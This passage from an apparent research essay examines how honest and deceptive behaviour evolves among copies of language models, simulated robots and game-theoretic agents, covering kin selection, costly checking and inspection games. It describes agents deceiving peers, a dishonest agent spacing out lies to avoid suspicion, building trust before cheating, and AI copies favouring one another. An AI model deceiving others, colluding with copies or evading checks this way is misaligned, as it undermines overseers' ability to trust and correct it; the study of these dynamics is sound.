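The first copy could still change. If its second bluff failed, its average would fall to 0 and it would become honest too. A copy keeps bluffing as long as it has had at least two successes for every failure (assuming that it bluffs when the two averages are equal). Its lead over this limit rises by 1 with each success and falls by 2 with each failure. For a running score of this kind, the chance of never falling below zero is the average rise per step divided by the chance of a rise:

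chance of bluffing forever = (0.8 − 2 × 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5

In a large population, half of the copies would therefore end up honest and half would go on bluffing, without any selection. If a developer then copied the records of the best earners, selection would favour the bluffers.

The split lasts only because the honest copies never try bluffing again. If the second copy bluffed at random in one deal out of twenty, two successful bluffs would raise its average to 1, and it would go back to bluffing regularly. With enough random trials, every copy would learn that bluffing yields more.

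Training with shared parameters also removes the split. Developers commonly give agents that are trained together one set of network parameters, and Govoni and colleagues point out that this restricts individuality. If the two copies in the example pooled their first results, the average for bluffing would be 0 and both would become honest. If a thousand copies pooled theirs, the average would be close to 1.8 and all of them would bluff. Sharing makes the copies alike, but the payoffs and the amount of experience they pool determine whether they become honest or bluff.

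Copies of a language model that keep separate notes could diverge in the same way. A copy that wrote "bluffing backfires" in its memory file after one bad deal might avoid bluffing for as long as it read that file, while the other copies kept bluffing. Retraining the model on all the copies' transcripts would have the same effect as pooling.

Govoni and colleagues doubt that randomness alone can produce differences as wide as those among animals. They also name counterparts to the other two explanations: an agent that interacts with others may gain from being predictable, and a shared economy can create different niches. They report no new experiment, but in their earlier simulations an evolutionary algorithm produced a range of strategies that performed equally well. Nobody has tested whether that range would survive if each agent learned by itself.

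### Copies of a language model that drifted apart

In their 2024 experiment, Takata and colleagues placed ten copies of Llama 2, a small open-weight model, on a grid for 100 steps. The agents had no task and no assigned personality. They moved, exchanged messages and kept memories much as in the group's later bar experiment. Each agent took the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types, before the first step and after the last. Nine of the ten began as the same type. By the end there were five types, and the most common type had four agents.

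Experience seems to have shaped the agents' behavior. Agents that met others tended to stop and stay where they were, while those that met nobody mostly kept moving. Agents in the same group came to send similar messages but kept distinct memories. In repeated runs, fewer personality types developed when the agents could not exchange messages.

The change of type is weaker evidence than it looks. On three of the four scales, the agents began near the middle, where a few changed answers are enough to change the type. Two agents answered slightly differently from the rest before anything had happened, when the agents differed only in name and position. Most importantly, the researchers gave the test only at the start and the end, whereas the fish experiments tested the same individuals repeatedly to distinguish habits from passing states. Takata and colleagues' agents also had no offspring,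 so the experiment could not show whether the differences were heritable.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation based on Sugarscape, a computer model in which agents gather food on a grid. The agents were copies of GPT-4o-mini with the same system prompt. They collected energy and could spend 150 units to produce an offspring. The prompt did not tell them to reproduce, but they did, and the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, while a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a range of reproductive strategies.

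An agent with no policy of waiting might still have had more energy when it reproduced, because it was surrounded by food. Individual agents were not very consistent either. Masumori and Ikegami fitted a formula relating the variance of an agent's energy at reproduction to its average: variance = 1.06 × average^1.80. An agent that reproduced at 400 units on average would then have a standard deviation of about 226 units, more than half its average. Each agent's memory also reached back only three steps, so it could keep a plan only by repeatedly writing it down. Masumori and Ikegami did not test whether offspring waited as long as their parents, so it is unknown whether selection could have acted on the differences.

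Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, argues that lasting differences require reflection to change an agent's internal tendencies, and that storing reflections as text is not enough. In Liu's main test, which used no language model, initially identical agents developed distinct and stable habits when their reflections changed a table of probabilities for moving between moods such as calm and alert. Agents that only stored their reflections did not, but the test's rules kept their tables fixed, which more or less guaranteed the result. For language models, the memory transplants by Alisch and colleagues suggest otherwise, since text alone moved an agent's behaviour well towards its donor's.

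Alisch and colleagues also found a pattern that looks like feedback. Most pairs of agents that began talking soon fell silent, but the longer a pair had kept talking, the more likely it was to continue. After seven consecutive hours, the chance of continuing levelled off near 90%. Talking may have strengthened the tie, or pairs that suited each other from the start may have lasted longer. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The agents had different personas, and certain pairs kept forming when the researchers restarted the same world. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as chance would predict, even allowing for how sociable each agent was. Restarting a world of otherwise identical agents several times would show whether their roles came from accidents or from small differences in their names and positions.

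### When copies converge instead

Copies of a model can converge on the same behavior even when each has its own private memory. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two random agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they did not. Every agent could see its own last five rounds but did not know that it belonged to a larger population. With each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also settled on one letter.

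The agents began by choosing more or less at random and built up different memories, so they had the same opportunity to drift apart as Takata and colleagues' agents. But their payoffs favoured conformity. A letter succeeds more often the more agents use it, so any chance lead tends to grow. This is positive frequency dependence, the opposite of what preserves a mix of Hawks and Doves. Chance still decides which letter the whole group adopts, so two separate groups of the same copies can end up with different conventions, even though each group is uniform.

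Memory was essential to this. In a version with two letters, Ashery and colleagues found that an agent whose first round succeeded repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, while one whose first round failed switched 97.3% of the time. If agents always followed that rule, a mismatched pair would swap letters and neither letter would spread. An agent that considers several past rounds can learn which letter is more common.

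Copies should therefore converge when they benefit from matching and can learn what the others do. When they benefit from differing, they need something to set them apart, such as chance, a label or a separate history. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested thirteen models in single-round games, telling each that its partner ran the same model. Copies generally did well when both gained from choosing alike. When they had to choose differently, several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result and would have done better by randomising independently. The two leading commercial models did much better, so this failure is not inevitable.

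Thinking about its partner does not necessarily help a copy act differently, because its prediction may only repeat its own reasoning. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), copies that had to pick different targets never completed the task at temperature 0, even when the prompt assigned leader and follower roles. Random sampling led them to pick different targets on some steps, but made them less successful at tasks that required the same target.

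The same problem can affect a whole population. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studies the Minority Game, in which agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the smaller side win. Strong models lost their advantage as more copies of them joined, and the evidence is consistent with the copies making the same choices. In the bar experiment by Takata and colleagues, 20 copies had to avoid crowding a bar. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity, so the copies had only partly learned to avoid crowding.

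A convention copies have settled on can also change. Ashery and colleagues took populations that already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used another. Once these agents reached a critical share, which depended on the model and the letter, all the others switched to that letter. When copies are rewarded for matching each other, a minority with a fixed instruction can therefore change the whole population's behaviour without replacing any copy.

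## Robots that evolved to hide food from each other

The copies in the naming game gained by matching each other, but an agent competing for something scarce may lose out by revealing what it knows. Roboticists and biologists in Lausanne studied this conflict between 2007 and 2011 with simulated robots that searched for food and could switch on a light visible to the others. About 30 numbers controlled each robot, and nobody programmed it to signal or to mislead. Honest signals evolved in some conditions and deceptive ones in others. Deception in this functional sense can therefore arise in very simple systems, as *After 150 years of watching* (2022), an article on animal behaviour, points out.

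### The arena

Each robot drove on two tracks and had a camera with a 360-degree view, a ring around its body that could glow blue, and sensors on its underside. The arena was three metres square, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper beneath them. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food or lost a point if it was at the poison. Each trial lasted a minute.

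A small neural network used what the robot sensed to set the speed of each track and switch the blue light on or off. The robots did not learn during a trial, and their behaviour depended on the network weights they inherited. After each generation, the software picked the parents, sometimes recombined the weights of two parents, and added random mutations. The first generation had random weights, so its robots drove around aimlessly.

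Producing blue light carried no penalty, but a light near the food helped other robots find it. Only eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away from the food. A robot that showed others the food therefore risked losing its place.

### Where honest and deceptive signals evolved

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied whether the ten robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the parents of the next generation were the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. They ran 20 populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations under each of the four combinations, and the same number of populations with the blue lights disabled to see whether signalling helped.

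| Colony members | Parents | Signals that evolved | Scores compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Honest | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Honest | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Honest | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Deceptive | Lower |

When clones reproduced by colony, two honest systems evolved. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Lighting up near the food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, but no population switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would no longer have matched the others. Chance decided which convention a population adopted, as with the letters in the naming game.

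When unrelated robots reproduced individually, they lit up far from the food in all 20 populations. In 17 of the 20, they were still attracted to blue light, so the signal drew competitors away from the food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved before the misleading signal. Early robots lit up at random, and those that had found the food stayed there, so there was more blue light near the food and approaching it helped robots find food. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then exploit this attraction. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following the light no longer helped robots find food.

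Clones were honest in both cases because a robot that loses its place at the food loses it to another with the same weights, so those weights spread just as well. Unrelated robots in the best colonies were honest because all members of a winning colony reproduce equally, so a robot's prospects depend only on the colony's total score. If the sender loses 1 point by signaling and the others gain 3, the total rises by 2 and the colony is more likely to win.

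When selection acts on whole colonies, a poor forager in a good colony leaves as many offspring as the best forager there. This is a form of free-riding, and it slows the evolution of other skills. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony had the lowest scores of the four groups. A developer who rewards whole teams of AI agents would face a similar trade-off, since team scores encourage helpful messages but make it harder to remove weak members.

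### Why the robots never stopped revealing the food

A second study, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), looked more closely at unrelated robots that reproduced individually. It again used 20 populations of 100 groups of ten robots, evolved for 500 generations. In one version, the robots' lights were on at random half the time. Once robots could find the food and stay there, blue light became concentrated around it, revealing its location even though no robot was using the light as a signal. Within about ten generations, the robots had evolved to approach blue light.

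The researchers then let the use of the light evolve. They measured how much the light revealed on a scale from 0, when its direction was unrelated to the direction of the food, to 1, when it always indicated where the food was. This figure peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply until generation 46. The robots deceived each other mainly by withholding the signal. Those near the food had their lights on half the time at first, but only about 12% of the time by the end. After generation 52, the robots lit up less near the food than near the poison.

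The light never became completely uninformative. Even in generation 500 the robots were slightly attracted to it. On a scale from −1 (always moving away) to 1 (always approaching), their attraction averaged 0.06, compared with 0.2 when the lights were random.

Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. When many robots light up near food, others gain by following the light, so lighting up there attracts competitors and selection acts strongly against it. As more robots stay dark, light becomes a poorer guide to food and robots respond to it less. Lighting up near food then does a robot little harm, so selection hardly acts against it, while mutation keeps producing robots that do it.

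A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let x be the share of robots that light up near the food, and suppose that mutation adds to this share at a rate u while selection removes a fraction s of it per generation. The share settles where the two balance:

u = sx, so x = u/s

With u = 0.001 and s = 0.1, only 1% of robots light up. But if the penalty shrinks along with the share, so that s = kx, the balance becomes:

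u = kx², so x = √(u/k)

With the same mutation rate and k = 0.1, the share is 10%. Because selection weakens, the minority is ten times as large. It is also less sensitive to the mutation rate, so a hundredfold cut in that rate now reduces it only tenfold.

The researchers tried such a cut from generation 250 onwards. On average, lighting up near the food fell only by a third, from 12% of the time to 8%. This may be partly because robots with fewer harmful mutations foraged better and crowded around the food more, so that even infrequent lights revealed its location. The average may also understate the cut's effect in most populations. The standard deviation across populations was 0.24, close to the maximum possible for shares that average 0.08, so most populations had probably almost stopped lighting up near the food, while one or two still did so nearly all the time.

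Direct evidence for the feedback is modest. Selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

At the normal mutation rate, the robots' behavior remained very varied. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average. These figures combine all 20 populations, but most of the variety lay within populations. The standard deviation in how often robots lit up near the food was 0.28 among individuals and 0.10 among population averages.

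The few robots that still reveal the food are more honest than the others. Unlike rare Hawks in the Hawk-Dove game, they do slightly worse than the majority, and they would eventually disappear if mutation stopped.

The same process could preserve dishonest habits. If other agents have learned to ignore a certain false claim, making it may not help or hurt an agent much. The instruction to make the claim could then survive in copied prompts for a long time, and users who edit prompts would keep introducing new versions. Selection would do little to reduce this variety, so an operator would have to limit the editing or remove the instruction directly.

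### Honesty rises with relatedness

In both studies the unrelated robots had no clones in their groups. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested intermediate cases by mixing clones with other robots in groups of eight. For example, in a group with seven robots of one type and one of another, two randomly chosen robots are clones 75% of the time, so the relatedness is 0.75. The researchers tested relatedness levels of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1, with 30 populations of 100 groups at each. The best individuals reproduced, again for 500 generations.

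The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated the food (a correlation of 0.58) and the better they scored (0.64). Most of the improvement in scores came before full relatedness, and scores at a relatedness of 0.75 and 1 did not differ significantly. In a control experiment with robots that could not see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on scores, so the benefit came from the signals. Unrelated robots scored lower when they could see the light than when they could not.

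How often robots lit up was a poor guide to their honesty. Where they lit up varied with relatedness, but how often they did so showed no significant overall relationship with it. Among clones, populations that lit up more scored much better (a correlation of 0.88), while among unrelated robots they scored worse (−0.49). An operator who monitors AI agents would likewise learn little from counting their messages without checking whether the messages are true.

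Other experiments found the same pattern. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots paired with clones evolved to help their partners, while robots with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (2015) describes a selection experiment in which bacteria that coordinate by releasing signal molecules signalled less as relatedness fell.

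### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when costly help can spread. Suppose that agents meet in pairs and that a helper pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Let H be the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, and N the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper. Then:

helper's payoff = bH − c

non-helper's payoff = bN

helper's advantage = b(H − N) − c

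The difference H − N is the *relatedness*, r, so helping spreads when rb > c, which is *Hamilton's rule*. If partners are always clones, H is 1 and N is 0, so r is 1 and helping spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. If partners meet at random in a large population, H and N are equal, so r is 0 and helping declines however large the benefit is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) derives the rule from a general equation for selection and defines r as the covariance between the partners' traits divided by the variance of the trait. For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, this ratio equals H − N.

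In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the prediction with robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give a reward to the other seven robots in its group. They combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b) and ran 20 populations for each combination. Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither behaviour, and the level of sharing drifted to different values in different populations.

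Whether sharing or selfishness won, mutation kept a little of the other in the population. The losing behaviour was rarer the further r was from c/b, because selection against it was stronger.

### Are copies of one model kin?

The cloned robots were honest with one another, which seems to suggest that copies of an AI model should be too. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will be far more closely related to one another than to people, so kin selection will tend to make them favour each other. (He misstates Hamilton's condition as requiring the cost-benefit ratio to be greater than relatedness, but his argument uses the correct version.) Shulman (2010) had earlier argued, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, that evolutionary pressures on copies of software that emulates human brains would favour groups whose members sacrifice themselves for the group.

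But Hamilton's rule depends only on similarity in the trait under selection, compared with the population average. All the robots in these experiments had the same body, sensors and network layout, but this did not make the unrelated ones honest, because they inherited different weights. Copies of a language model share their weights but may inherit different prompts. If selection acts on the prompts, relatedness has to be measured on the prompts.

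Suppose 1,000 copies of one model meet in random pairs, and half are prompted to report truthfully and half to mislead. An honest agent's partner has a 499/999 chance of being honest, and a deceptive agent's partner has a 500/999 chance. Relatedness is the difference between these probabilities, about −0.001, which is practically zero even though the agents have identical weights. If a truthful report lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5, selection still favours the deceptive prompt. Relatedness is undefined for the weights themselves, because calculating it means dividing by their variance across agents, which is zero.

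The result changes if agents with the same prompt tend to meet each other. Suppose 40% of agents work with a partner that their operator has given the same prompt, and the rest still meet at random. Then H is 0.7, N is 0.3 and r is 0.4. The benefit weighted by relatedness is 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is more than the cost of 1, so honesty spreads.

Biologists and philosophers have applied similar reasoning to human culture. Birch (2017), in *The philosophy of social evolution part 5*, argues that a version of Hamilton's rule holds for beliefs and values if r measures cultural similarity, and that cultural relatedness can be low where genetic relatedness is high, or the reverse. He says the theory is at an early stage. One complication is that people also pick up beliefs from people other than their parents, just as users copy prompts from strangers. According to *Signalling and social learning in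 swarms of robots* (2025), robots that learn from each other can likewise come to give up some of their own chances of survival to help robots they share information with.

Even high relatedness is not enough to favor honesty if relatives compete mainly with each other. In the robot experiments, groupmates helped each other but competed for reproduction with the whole population. Suppose a developer instead gives every member of a team the same prompt and keeps the best agent from each team. Every team then passes on one prompt, however well it performs, so honesty within the team gives that prompt no advantage.

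Conversely, honesty can sometimes spread without relatedness. The simple rule assumes that the benefit of help does not depend on what the recipient does. Van Veelen shows that the rule needs an extra term when the benefit does depend on this. Suppose an honest agent loses 1 point, but gains 5 if its partner is also honest. Among unrelated agents, honesty then spreads if more than 20% of them are honest, and declines if fewer are. This is positive frequency dependence, as in the naming game.

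Copies may also cooperate without selection, because they reason that they will make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine language models in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, telling them how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%. Without this information, all but one of the models defected almost every time. When told, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. But GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%.

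The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and the likelihood that a similar partner would make the same choice, and seldom about the common good. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies are rare in practice because they need the same prompt as well as the same model and surrounding software. The models' reasoning therefore offers little protection when some copies are instructed to deceive, a case that a later experiment tests.

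When copies do help each other, it is hard to tell why. OpenAI's models have cooperated with other instances during training, often in ways that reduced their own chances of completing a task. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that such agents might value the group's success for its own sake, might help copies only because they have the same goals, or might find copies easier to coordinate with. An agent that values the group should keep helping a copy even when their rewards conflict, while an agent that helps only because of shared goals should stop. In simulations, they found that different models cooperated for different reasons, and that changing the description of the task could change a model's behaviour dramatically.

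## Cheats and checkers: why costly checking keeps some dishonesty alive

The foraging robots could learn to ignore a light, but they had no way to find out which robots signalled honestly. Even when agents can look up a partner's record before trusting it, some dishonesty usually survives if the lookup uses resources, because checking stops being worthwhile once nearly every partner is honest.

McNamara, Stephens and colleagues modelled this in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2008), using a game in which a truster decides whether to trust a partner. If the truster refuses, both earn a small payoff, s. If it trusts and the partner cooperates, both earn a larger payoff, r. If the partner cheats, the partner earns 1, which is more than r, and the truster earns nothing. When trusters have no information about partners, a trusted partner does best to cheat, so trusters do best to refuse,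 and both earn s.

The researchers then let trusters give up some of their payoff to see some of a partner's past decisions. Some trusters always trusted, some always refused, and some checked and trusted only partners that had cooperated often enough. Each partner inherited a probability of cooperating between 0 and 1. Every individual played both roles at different times and inherited a separate trait for each, so one that checked others could still cheat when trusted.

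When checking was impossible, the most common probability of cooperating was zero. When trusters could see one past decision, checking spread only if mutation kept partners varied enough, and partners then became more trustworthy. When trusters could see two or more decisions, two kinds of partner could coexist, one that always cheated and one that cooperated at least some of the time.

The payoffs in one of these runs, s = 0.56 and r = 0.77, show how that split can last. Suppose that 48% of trusters never check, and 52% trust only partners that cooperated both times. A partner that always cheats earns about 0.77, and so does one that cooperates 96% of the time. A partner that cooperates half the time earns only 0.76, because it fails most checks and still gives up much of what it could take from trusters that never check. (The run also contained refusers and some more lenient checkers, so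 its exact numbers differ.)

Checking is worthwhile only if partners differ, and in this model they keep differing only if some trusters check. Sasha Dall, one of the model's creators, explained in *Study Shows How We Evolved Different Personalities* (2008) that a limited number of checkers is enough to keep partners trustworthy. Once there are that many, the other trusters do better with a fixed habit that takes no effort.

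### How many cheat and how many check

A simpler example has only honest partners and cheats, and a check always reveals which is which. Trusting an honest partner pays 1, trusting a cheat pays −1 and refusing pays 0. A check costs c, and a checker then trusts only honest partners. If x is the share of cheats among partners:

blind trust's payoff = (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x

checking's payoff = (1 − x) − c

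These are equal when x = c. With a checking cost of 0.1, checking spreads when more than 10% of partners cheat and declines when fewer do. (If a check cost more than 0.5, trusters would start refusing everyone before checking became worthwhile.)

Now suppose an honest partner earns 1 when trusted, while a cheat earns 2 if the truster doesn't check and 0 if the truster does. If y is the share of trusters that check, a cheat earns 2(1 − y) on average. Cheats and honest partners therefore earn the same when half the trusters check. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when 10% of partners cheat and 50% of trusters check.

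The share of cheats depends on the trusters' payoffs, and the share of checkers depends on the partners' payoffs. This leads to some odd results:

| Change to the example | Partners that cheat | Trusters that check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| A caught cheat pays a fine of 2 | 10% | 25% |
| An unchecked cheat earns 1.25 instead of 2 | 10% | 20% |
| A check costs 0.02 instead of 0.1 | 2% | 50% |
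| Trusting a cheat loses 2 instead of 1 | 5% | 50% |

Making cheating less profitable reduces checking but leaves the number of cheats unchanged. The fine increases successful cheating from 5% to 7.5% of meetings because fewer trusters check. Making checking easier reduces the number of cheats, as does increasing the victim's loss, which makes trusters more careful.

The same result appears in the Inspection Game, in which citizens choose whether to commit a crime and inspectors choose whether to inspect. At the balance point, the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal. Neither the penalty nor the criminal's gain affects it. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, found that penalties matter again in finite populations, where chance eventually eliminates one type of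 citizen and one type of inspector. Crime was likely to die out if penalties were either very high or barely above the criminal's gain. It was most likely to take over if penalties were moderate.

When inspectors were very rare, penalties again made no difference. Crime died out if it started above the balance point and took over if it started below, probably because the few inspectors all switched early on to whichever option had the highest payoff at the time. These outcomes are permanent only because a type that disappears from the model never returns. Among AI agents, a user could reintroduce cheating by writing a new prompt.

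### Why the shares circle

In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks do worse as they become more common, which brings their share straight back to the balance point. A cheat's payoff depends on the number of checkers, not directly on the number of other cheats, so the correction comes late. The replicator equation for the two roles gives:

rate of change of cheats' share = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

rate of change of checkers' share = y(1 − y)(x − c)

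Suppose again that c is 0.1, and start with 30% cheats and 50% checkers. Checkers do better than trusters who don't check, so checkers increase and cheats decline. Checkers keep increasing until cheats fall to 10%. By then two thirds of trusters check, and cheats do worse than honest agents, so cheats keep declining, to about 1.4%, while trusters give up checking. Once fewer than half of trusters check, cheats increase again, and the population eventually returns to its starting point and repeats the cycle forever. Cheats average exactly 10% over each cycle, because otherwise the checkers' share would not return to where it began.

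Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a mathematical survey, that the equation for two roles never draws a population towards a mixed balance point, whatever the game. In games with this kind of cycle, the shares can settle if each imitator observes at least two others instead of one. If imitators observe very many others, the shares follow Maynard Smith's version of the equation, in which a type's growth depends on its payoff divided by the population's average.

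Population size also affects whether a mix of strategies lasts. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) compared two ways strategies can spread in a similar two-role game. When individuals compared themselves with one random peer, chance made the swings in the strategies' shares grow in any finite population until one strategy disappeared. When individuals reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, the shares settled in large populations, but the swings grew in small ones.

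A small, steady supply of new cheats, honest partners, checkers and blind trusters can also make the shares settle close to the original balance point, because it adds most to whichever type has become rare. In McNamara and colleagues' richer model, which included mutation, some runs settled but others cycled. In one cycle, trusters stopped checking because partners were trustworthy, and cheating spread. Trusters then began refusing everyone, which removed the advantage of cheating, and trustworthiness recovered. Lasting splits and runs that never settled both became more common as trusters could see more past decisions.

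### Language models that pay to check

For AI agents, the trusters could be purchasing agents and the partners sales agents, all copies of one model. Some users might tell their purchasing agents to verify every offer, and others might tell theirs to save time. Selection could then act on those instructions and on instructions to sell honestly or dishonestly.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether language models adjust their checking to a teammate's record. Four agents could escape a room only if one of them submitted a four-part password, and each knew one part. An agent could spend a coin to work out another part itself. A wrong password killed the agent that submitted it, but if nobody submitted a password, a randomly chosen agent died. Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a scripted teammate.

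With a reliable teammate, four of the six models tested checked roughly 60–85% less than they did without memory of earlier games. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks a game to 0.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 4.9 to 1.3. When the teammate gave wrong answers in two games after three reliable ones, Opus averaged 2.5 checks a game. These models behaved much like the trusters in the example, who check less when partners are honest and more when partners are dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checking. It had the lowest scores of the six models, mostly because its copies kept checking and none of them submitted a password.

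The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After failures in two consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate's part. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5, it aimed only 24% there, about the share it would get if checks were spread evenly. A dishonest agent might therefore avoid suspicion by spacing out its lies. But Chen ran each failure pattern only ten times per model, and the failures were scripted errors in simple arithmetic. The teammate also could not respond to a drop in checking, so the experiment tested only the trusters' half of the cycle.

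In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) modelled both halves, with users as the trusters and AI developers as the partners. Some users checked every time, while others, after three good experiences, checked only a quarter of the time. Safe development cost a developer 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe development was only 0.1. When checking cost little, developers came to develop safely. When it cost 0.5, safe and unsafe development alternated. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe development, and users then abandoned the technology.

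Safe development survived higher checking costs when simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying each other, because random exploration kept some checkers in the population. At a checking cost of 2, safe development collapsed when agents chose at random 1% of the time, but 56% of developers remained safe when agents chose at random 10% of the time.

In this model, unlike in the worked example, a large enough penalty prevents cheating. A developer pays the penalty whenever someone uses its unsafe product, whether or not that user has checked, so if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, safe development is stable even when no user checks. A penalty that depends on the users' own checks would again weaken their reason to check.

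### What would end the cheating

If checking is free, checkers do better than blind trusters whenever there are any cheats, so checkers increase until cheating no longer gives an advantage. Once the cheats are gone, though, checkers and blind trusters earn the same. Chance could then reduce the share of checkers below half, and a new cheat could spread. A platform could prevent this by making the free check compulsory. Agents that can read a partner's code or prompt might be able to check almost for free, but reading also takes computing time.

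Shared records lower the cost of checking because many agents can use the result of one check. If ten agents split the cost of 0.1, the cost to each is 0.01 and the share of cheats falls to 1%. But if agents can read the record without contributing, each does better by leaving the checking to others, which is a form of free-riding. Records can also be false. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may have to verify reviews before relying on them, and that language models make plausible fake reviews easier to produce. A software agent can also escape a bad record if its owner can restart it under a new name.

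An agent can behave well until others trust it and then cheat, even when its record is accurate. Perret and colleagues include this strategy in their model of repeated games. If a partner checks one round in four once it trusts the agent, the agent cheats for about four rounds on average before a check exposes it.

Cheating can disappear if somebody keeps checking even when checking doesn't pay. Suppose a marketplace operator inspects a fixed share q of deals and blocks any that involve a cheat. In the worked example, a cheat then earns at most 2(1 − q) on average. If the operator inspects more than half of all deals, honest agents always earn more than cheats, and the cheats die out.

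Inspecting fewer deals can lead to more cheating than inspecting none. When q is 0.3, the operator catches some of the cheats, which makes blind trust safer, so agents check less themselves. Blind trust and checking then do equally well when the share of cheats is c/(1 − q), or about 14%, compared with 10% without inspections.

A fine does reduce cheating when the inspection rate is fixed. If caught cheats pay a fine of 8, a cheat earns at most 2(1 − q) − 8q, which is less than an honest partner's 1 whenever q is above 0.1. The operator needs to inspect only slightly more than a tenth of deals, but it must keep inspecting after the cheats have gone. If it cuts the inspection budget because inspectors no longer find anything, cheating can return.

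## One language model given honest and deceptive instructions

A user can make one copy of a language model honest and another deceptive by changing a few sentences of the prompt. Experiments on which copies do better have had conflicting results. In one, deception either took over or died out, depending on how common it was at the start. In another, it died out. In a third, agents that revised their own strategies lied more and won more often. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the victims could do about a lie.

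### Programs that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave each copy of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, one of three instructions. All three told the agent to maximise its score, and plain maximisers were told little else. Cooperative agents were told to do this as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but to defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were allowed, but not ordered, to consider misleading the opponent wherever this helped them, for example through the way they wrote their code.

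Each agent wrote a Python program to choose its moves, and each program received the opponent's source code as input. Such *open-source games* allow agreements that ordinary games do not. Suppose a program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, but if one submits anything else, the other's program defects. The pair of identical programs is a *program equilibrium*, meaning neither player can gain by changing its program while the other keeps its own.

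Kimi-K2 could read code well enough for such games. It predicted whether each of 239 programs would cooperate throughout a ten-move game against a partner that always cooperates. When it reasoned step by step, it was right for 87% of the programs, and it was still right for 83% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

Each pair of types played ten runs of ten rounds. In every round, both agents wrote new programs after seeing the opponent's previous program and all earlier results, and the two programs then played a ten-move game. Half of the experiment used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the other half used the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid and each owns one colour of coin. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if it belongs to the opponent, the opponent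 loses 2 points, so cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

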